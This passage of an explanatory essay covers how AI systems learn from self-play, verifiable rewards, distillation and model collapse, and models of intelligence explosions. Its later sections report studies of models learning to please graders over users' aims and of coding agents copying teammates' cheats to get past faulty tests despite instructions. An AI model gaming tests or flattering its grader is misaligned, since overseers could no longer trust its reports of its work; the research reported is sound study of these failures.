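AlphaProof and a separate DeepMind program, which solved the geometry problem, together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the first medal-level result for an AI system. People translated the questions into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, which like AlphaProof combines a trained model with tree search, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Two more systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for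 undergraduates.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which started from random weights, AlphaProof's had first learned from code and mathematics that people had written, including proofs in Lean. Without that preparation, it would have typed random symbols.

### Rewarding language models for right answers

AlphaProof could only write Lean, whereas a language model can attempt a problem in ordinary words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning later trains it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

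A common version of this compares several attempts at the same problem. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, trace it to the Chinese company DeepSeek and note that it needs no separate network to estimate values, as AlphaGo did. Each attempt receives a number called its advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

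Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

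In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it worked solutions. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model also began to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its own steps, though nobody had shown it how to do so at this stage.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

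In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay at about the right difficulty. A fixed list of problems does not adjust to the model, so after a while the model solves some of them every time and the rest never, and it learns nothing from either group.

One remedy is to let the model write new problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues did this in *Absolute Zero* (2025), using puzzles about short computer programs and the programming language Python as the checker. One round of their loop works like this:

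1. The model acts as the setter. It looks at a few earlier puzzles, then writes a new program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that crash or that give different outputs on different runs.
3. The same model acts as the solver. It sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest, which may be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself.
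4. Python checks the answer, and the solver scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. The setter's score depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts. It is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate.
6. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise both scores, and the next round begins.

The setter scores 0.75 if the solver gets two of its eight attempts right, and 0.25 if the solver gets six right. The setter therefore scores highest by writing puzzles that the solver can only just solve, and these become harder as the solver improves.

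The researchers started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They applied it to a coding model with seven billion weights, whose average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by 10.2 points to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

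The "zero" in the name means that none of the problems came from people. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human code and text, without which it could not have written a working program in the first step.

The loop also depends on Python always giving the right output. R-Zero, another system that Liu and colleagues describe, alternates between training a "Challenger" that sets problems and a "Solver" that answers them. Its problems are mathematical questions in ordinary language, which no program can check, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. R-Zero's developers found that the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds as the questions got harder, so a loop that checks its work by majority vote can end up training on its own mistakes.

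### Where mathematics stands

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement he found, a rescaled square grid, gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs is at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture because it concerns growth, although the extra factor, n^0.014, reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10²¹ points. The model built the arrangements using algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to matter for this problem.

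On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems. It had given its model about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

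Most of the 372 results were general proofs, which usually require an argument that covers infinitely many cases. Only 78 were counterexamples, although Patel describes AI's progress as skewed towards the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples.

Later that month, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. It states that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time, so they are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. The model's proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and that OpenAI had the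 proof on 18 October and a version in Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt on it by the company's model Claude. Claude failed, but improved a longstanding result about what fraction of the zeros obey the hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

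Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they did it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written proof checkers accepted it. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein also found no errors in his own check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

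Nobody yet understands the whole argument. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge has not mastered large parts of it and that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. This is encouraging for learning by trial, because a checker that can verify a proof no person can follow can keep supplying rewards after a model has surpassed its human teachers, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

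### How much of this is due to reinforcement learning

OpenAI did not explain how it trained the models when it announced the unit-distance result and the 372 October results. It describes the May model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no added program for searching through proof strategies, so the model was not simply a larger version of AlphaProof.

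Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding largely to models learning from their own attempts, and DeepSeek's published results show how large the effect can be, so reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot. But the newest models also differ from earlier ones in their pretraining and in how long they can work on a problem, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change added.

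The amount of human help also differed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine as reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude with expert knowledge. The same article quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Riemann proof relied on existing human knowledge to go beyond it.

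### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

AlphaGo Zero gained all its skill from games against itself, but a language model learns a great deal in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts. If reinforcement learning then improves its mathematics, the model may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve some of the time.

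Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The invented figures below show why the number of attempts matters. In them, half the problems are routine and half are hard.

| Model | Success per attempt, routine | Success per attempt, hard | Problems solved with 1 attempt | Problems solved with 256 attempts |
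|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model solves almost three times as many problems as the untrained one when each gets a single attempt. But over 256 attempts the untrained model solves twice as many, because it still occasionally produces an approach that the trained model no longer produces.

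Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. Trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models also already had a fair chance of producing the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that current training of this kind makes a model more efficient without extending what it can solve. Several of them had also worked on Absolute Zero, so they were not opposed to the method.

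Wen, Liu and colleagues soon challenged the conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They pointed out that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of tries at a question whose answer is a whole number below 1,000. When they required the reasoning to be right as well, the trained model outperformed the original on competition problems from two years at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Lucky guesses cannot fully explain the original models' success, though, because Yue and colleagues had read some of their solutions to very hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases.

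Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. Afterwards it solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the original model did poorly, but on some mathematics tests where it was already strong, the researchers saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had.

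The clearest evidence for new ability comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented a set of operations on strings of letters, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and taught a model each operation separately. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled the model to handle longer combinations it had not been trained on, whereas training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not. The unit-distance proof also combined known ideas in a way nobody had tried, but it does not show whether the model acquired that ability in pretraining or afterwards.

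These results are consistent with each other if the outcome depends on the type of problem and the length of training. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes a model reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar kinds can extend the range of problems it solves.

Reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent, it succeeds more than a third of the time. In practice, a success matters only if it is common enough for the checker to find and reward. If any possible success counted, even AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing new, since a random player with unlimited tries would eventually produce a brilliant game.

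AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can learn without human knowledge when random attempts sometimes succeed. In mathematics and programming, random attempts almost never succeed, and every system described here learned from human writing first. So far, learning by trial has worked outside games only as a supplement to human knowledge.

### Good questions and weak checkers

A proof checker can reward a model for answering a question but not for asking a good one. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord considers asking good questions the more important skill. The statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that worked through them all, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Quickly judging how interesting each statement is would not help, because there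 are too many to look at. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while generating only a tiny fraction of the others.

Ord ranks founding new fields higher still. Nothing prevented people in antiquity from inventing probability theory, and someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon. But nobody thought of them for about two thousand years.

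He found very little evidence in August that AI systems could do either. He reasoned that without a good test of whether a model asks good questions, there is no reliable reward for training it by trial. He allowed that the skill might still emerge unplanned, through pretraining or as a by-product of learning to prove things.

Later results don't undermine his main point, because people chose the problems, but they do weaken any suggestion that AI can only apply standard techniques. Ord lists powerful new methods among the other important kinds of mathematical work. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof, a way to imitate an older method in a setting where one of its central concepts had no obvious meaning. AI research may also depend less on good questions than mathematics does, as Patel argues.

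When no rule or experiment can show whether an attempt succeeded, a laboratory can ask people to grade it or train another model to do so. Liu and colleagues warn that if the grader's criteria differ from the real aim, training may move the system away from that aim, and that errors can build up from one round to the next.

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely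 to do what the grader would reward.

The run included no safety training, so the effect may be smaller in the models that companies release. The effect would do no harm in Go, where the rules determine the score and a model can score well only by winning. A model that advises on law or policy could learn to write whatever convinces its grader, and its score would rise whether or not its advice improved.

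## What machines gain and lose by learning from other machines

In the systems described so far, a model gained new skill from its own attempts and a checker. A laboratory can also train a model on another model's output, or have many copies share what they learn, which usually costs much less. The timing of a singularity depends partly on whether this produces knowledge that none of the machines had or only spreads what one of them already had. Copying alone adds no knowledge and usually loses some. Models surpass the ones they learn from when something else contributes, such as a search, a checker or fresh data.

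### Why a distilled model usually ends up near its teacher

A network that recognises photographs gives every possible label a probability. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a trained network shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These probabilities contain information about which things look alike that the correct label lacks, so a second network can learn more from the first network's probabilities than from the label alone.

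Such small probabilities would barely affect training, so the researchers enlarged them. A network computes a score z for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent. At a temperature of 4, they are 77, 17 and 6 per cent, which makes the resemblance between cars and trucks easy to learn. The student trains at the higher temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

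Its loss has the same form as the second term of AlphaGo Zero's:

loss = − Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability)

The training loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned only from the correct labels, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

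Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87 per cent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 per cent after the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

Language models can learn in the same way from a teacher's probabilities for the next token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared many pairs of teachers and students, ranging from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Some students predicted text better than their teachers did, but distillation could not beat training directly on the text when both methods had enough data or computing power. A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

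Companies also use distillation to combine models. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. A single student then attempted problems from every subject and learned from the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token of its attempt. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the student scored between 2.2 points below and 1.8 points above the specialists on seven tests. DeepSeek-V4 drew on more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Such a student has a wider range of skills than any one specialist, but almost all of its skill already existed in one of the specialists.

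### What lets a student surpass its teacher

A student can do better than a single teacher by learning from several at once. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. A typical network classified 58.9 per cent of short slices of speech correctly, and averaging the ten networks' predictions raised this to 61.1 per cent. A single student trained on those averages reached 60.8 per cent. A teacher can also do more calculation than its student, as tree search did in AlphaGo Zero.

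A checker also helps by discarding the teacher's failures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What to Practice and What to Trust*, using models that draw pictures from written requests. The teacher had become good at drawing the right number of objects in the right places through reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. In one version, the student learned from the teacher's first picture for each of 1,000 requests. In the other, it learned from the first picture that an automatic checker accepted, with up to 32 attempts per request.

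| Model | Score on 1,400 new requests |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 56.8 |
| Teacher | 85.4 |
| Student trained on the teacher's first pictures | 84.8 |
| Student trained on checked pictures | 90.5 |

Checking the teacher's examples improved the student in all eight repetitions of the experiment. A teacher that succeeds half the time has a 99.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, so a checker can use an unreliable teacher to supply correct examples. The student then learns to do at the first attempt what the teacher did only sometimes. But the teacher still did better than the student when it drew four pictures and only the best one counted. The student had become more reliable than its teacher, but it probably had not learned to draw anything the teacher could not.

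Learning from a checker does not guarantee that a student will overtake its teacher. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), two small students that learned only from a larger teacher reached 62 and 79 per cent of its average score on mathematics tests. The best of the students that also learned from a checker still finished 5.4 points behind the teacher.

Students occasionally outperform their teachers without a checker. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a teacher's probabilities only to decide which of the student's existing tendencies to strengthen. A student with eight billion weights averaged 76.1 per cent on six mathematics tests, against 73.8 for its larger teacher. Students with 1.7 billion weights stayed well below their teachers. The method builds on what the student learned in earlier training, so the successful student had a source of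 knowledge besides its teacher.

### Model collapse and its remedy

A laboratory may not be able to keep training models on other models' writing indefinitely. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that doing this repeatedly can make models steadily worse, which they called model collapse. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the output covers a narrow range that bears little resemblance to the original data.

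Rare things disappear because every sample is finite. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain word, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those sentences contains the word. The successor then has no example to learn from, and neither does any later model.

The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, but by the fifth generation the model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in every round, performance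 fell only slightly.

A simpler model shows how the range narrows. Suppose people's heights have a variance of 100, or a typical spread of 10 centimetres around the mean. The first model fits a bell curve to n of these heights, and each later model fits one to n heights drawn from the model before it. The standard fit measures variance around the sample's own mean, which is slightly closer to the sampled heights than the true mean is, so the fitted variance is on average (n − 1) ÷ n of the variance of the distribution they came from. With ten heights per generation, the expected variance after g generations is 100 × 0.9ᵍ.

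| Generation | Expected variance, 10 heights each | Corresponding spread | Expected variance, 1,000 heights each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 cm | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 7.7 cm | 99.5 |
| 10 | 35 | 5.9 cm | 99.0 |
| 20 | 12 | 3.5 cm | 98.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.7 cm | 95.1 |

A small correction to the formula removes this average loss, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor is 1.5 in one generation and 0.5 in the next, the variance falls to three-quarters of its original value.

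The spread shrinks slowly when there is plenty of data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that it disappears after roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples used to train each generation, and that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

These calculations also assume that each generation's data replace all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens when new data join the old instead. For a simple linear model, let E be the first model's error on new data. The error of the nth model is then:

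- E × n, if each generation's data replace the last
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if all the data stay

If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the squared error after ten generations is ten times what it was after the first. If all the data are kept, it is 1.55 times the first generation's error, and it never exceeds π²/6 times that error, or about 1.64 times, however many generations follow. This is because the nth generation supplies only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its random errors shift the fit 1/n as much as they would if it supplied all the data, and add 1/n² as much to the squared error.

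The researchers found a similar pattern in language models with up to 125 million weights, which they trained on short children's stories. Every model got worse when new stories replaced the old ones in each round, but the error stayed level or fell when all the stories were kept. In models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose when the data accumulated, but much more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the data that prevented collapse did not come directly from people.

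A model can stop improving even when its error is limited. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a result called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of machine-written data stops a model from improving as it gets more data. But according to later analyses described in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions, and collapse may be milder in realistic training.

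Models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. Laboratories can avoid the conditions that cause collapse by keeping human writing in their training data and selecting the machine-written text they add. Patel and Han's finding about better filtering and artificial data suggests that this works. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further and proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic data. Collapse therefore limits what a laboratory can gain from indiscriminate copying, but machine-written text has still helped models improve.

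### Copies that pool their experience

Copies of a model can share what they learn more directly by averaging their gradients. A gradient shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and therefore which way to adjust the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on one copy's examples would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies continue with 0.51.

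Hinton and colleagues described how Google trained an image-recognition network on 100 million labelled pictures. Many copies of the network processed different pictures at the same time. Each copy sent its average gradient to a central server, which updated the weights and sent the new values back. Even with many processors working in parallel, training took about six months.

If the copies have the same weights and process equal numbers of examples, averaging their gradients gives the same gradient that one copy would compute from all the examples. A single copy could therefore learn everything that a thousand copies learn from the same data, but the thousand copies can finish up to a thousand times sooner. The pooling that Hinton emphasises adds knowledge only when the copies have access to new information.

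Averaging weights requires each weight to do the same job in every copy. Two networks might each have one unit that detects horizontal edges and one that detects vertical edges, but in the opposite order. Both networks would work well, yet averaging their weights would produce two identical units that respond to a mixture of the two. Distillation avoids this problem because it matches outputs instead of weights. The teacher and student can have different sizes and designs if they give probabilities for the same labels or tokens. A student that learns only from a teacher's finished text does not need to use the same tokens.

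Even models that start with identical weights diverge if they train separately. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of combining their specialist models. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the performance of the model the specialists started from and 1 is the specialists' own performance. Averaging the weights scored 0.33, a more elaborate way of combining them scored 0.86, and distillation scored 0.94.

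### Mistakes and cheating spread too

A student can also learn its teacher's faults, and a checker stops only the ones it can detect. The main checker in the picture experiment compared boxes drawn around the objects. When a request specified one object on top of another, it accepted pictures in which the upper object floated in the air. The teacher often drew such pictures because its own reinforcement learning had used a similar rule. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the correct training pictures with floating ones. When these made up 9.8 per cent of the total, the student's accuracy at drawing objects in contact fell by 13.8 points. Using a checker that also tested for contact made accuracy 5.7 points higher than using the box checker.

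*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that more rounds of training on accepted answers do not fix the errors a checker cannot detect. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the checker catches 18 of them. Only 2 of the 82 accepted answers are wrong, but the checker cannot detect their errors, so the model keeps learning from them.

Removing bad examples by hand may not be enough either. One student learned to recognise 3s without having seen any, which suggests that students can also pick up unwanted behaviour that appears in none of their examples, at least if they learn from the teacher's full probabilities.

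Models can also affect one another without any change to their weights, by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct program would fail. Vaid forbade the agents to write code to get around the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

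These results come from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it examined, so most of the agents in the last row were copying a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as a sign that the system allows cheating, and that they may also learn a working method from it. The evidence supports both explanations, since agents copied an identical cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but many copied it whatever the label.

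Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The other commercial models in the comparison, which came from OpenAI, all cheated more after seeing one.

To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and set up one agent in each to cheat in every round. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings that the test was faulty kept the share after three rounds to 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

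Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. The effect mostly faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with figures of 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. But a laboratory could make the habit permanent by training its next model on accepted work that included cheats, though Vaid describes this as an open question. It matters for automated research because thousands of agents that build on one another's results could also build on one another's false successes.

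### Catching up and moving ahead

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves computing power only if the student's training budget is not too large and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A laboratory that needs only one model and has no teacher does better to train that model directly on data. Distillation therefore helps laboratories that are behind catch up more than it helps the leading laboratory advance.

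The leader still benefits, because a smaller model costs less to run. If a distilled model needs a tenth of the computation, the same hardware can run ten times as many copies. Training specialists in parallel and merging them can also shorten the time between one general model and the next. These savings could speed up AI research if the copies can do useful work on it, but they do not themselves produce new discoveries.

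Von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more capable ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI system might cross a similar threshold if it could examine and modify an adequate description of itself. They also report that existing self-improvement loops usually level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated rely on outside tests to keep improving.

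The distillation experiments suggest that outside tests are the more immediate need, since adding a checker was enough for the image-generating student to outperform its teacher. An AI laboratory can get new information by running experiments on its models' ideas, but only as fast as the experiments produce results.

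## Whether the feedback loop can run away or only speeds progress up

Once AI does much of a laboratory's research, progress could run away, settle at a faster pace or slow down. Fairly small changes in the assumptions are enough to change the outcome.

### One loop under four sets of assumptions

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. In his scenario, AI systems take over the engineering of faster computers, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite in year 4.

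Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the example instructive but points out that faster chips have needed more and more labour, and that nobody can produce a new generation instantly. The table adds these obstacles separately. One column sets a minimum of three months for each doubling. The last two have no minimum, but each doubling takes more work than the one before, 1.5 times as much in one column and 2.5 times in the other.

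| Doubling | Same work each time | Same work, 3-month minimum | 1.5 times the work | 2.5 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 3rd | 6 | 6 | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| 4th | 3 | 3 | 10.1 | 46.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 3 | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| Time for ten doublings | 4.0 years | 5.3 years | 7.5 years | 66.5 years |
| Speed becomes infinite | Year 4 | Never | Year 8 | Never |

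If the first doubling of the engineers' speed takes two years and each later doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the whole series takes 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or eight years. If each doubling requires 2.5 times as much work, it takes a quarter longer than the last and progress gradually slows. If each requires exactly twice as much work, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth.

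With the three-month minimum on doubling time, speed never becomes infinite, but it still rises 16-fold every year after the fourth doubling. By year 10 it is about 540 million times its starting value, compared with 32 times if people had continued at the old rate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that speed can reach infinity in a finite time even with a much slower speed-up than halving the doubling time at each step. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the nth n² times, all the generations together take 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so speed stays finite at every date.

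### The standard model

Most recent models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, usually measured by how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
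- λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the one before.

If the number of researchers stays constant, any β above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall over time. Jones argued that economies had kept growing because the number of researchers had grown.

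AI can change this by supplying the labour itself. If a laboratory uses an amount C of computing power to run AI researchers, and software twice as efficient lets it run twice as many, then L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, and A then reaches infinity in finite time. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. AI research therefore progresses faster than exponentially only if the benefit of extra labour, after crowding, outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

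The last two columns of the table use a λ of 1, with a β of 0.58 and 1.32 respectively. Crowding can reverse the result in the more favourable case, where β is 0.58. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last, so the loop would slow down instead of reaching infinity in year 8.

Papers often summarise these effects in one number, r, but define it differently. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use λ ÷ β. Both versions have a threshold of 1 and always fall on the same side of it, but their values can differ a lot. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.3, r is 1.6 by Ord's definition and 3 by the other. Keeping λ and β separate avoids the confusion.

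Ord also notes that this model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since A counts how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, not how clever they are. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues apply the equation to that case too, but to do so they assume that a gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call questionable.

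### Why infinity needs ever-shorter generations

The standard equation treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But a laboratory benefits from a model only after training it and putting it to work. Ord shows that these steps make a mathematical singularity much harder to reach.

Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and Aₙ the capability at the end of it. According to Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

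1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. Aₙ eventually passes every limit.

The proof depends on whether the generation times add up to a finite total. If they do not, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability on that date is finite. If the total is finite, infinitely many generations fit in before that much time has passed, and by the second condition they take capability past every limit.

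The conditions are separate, so enormous gains per generation cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

| Generation times | Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
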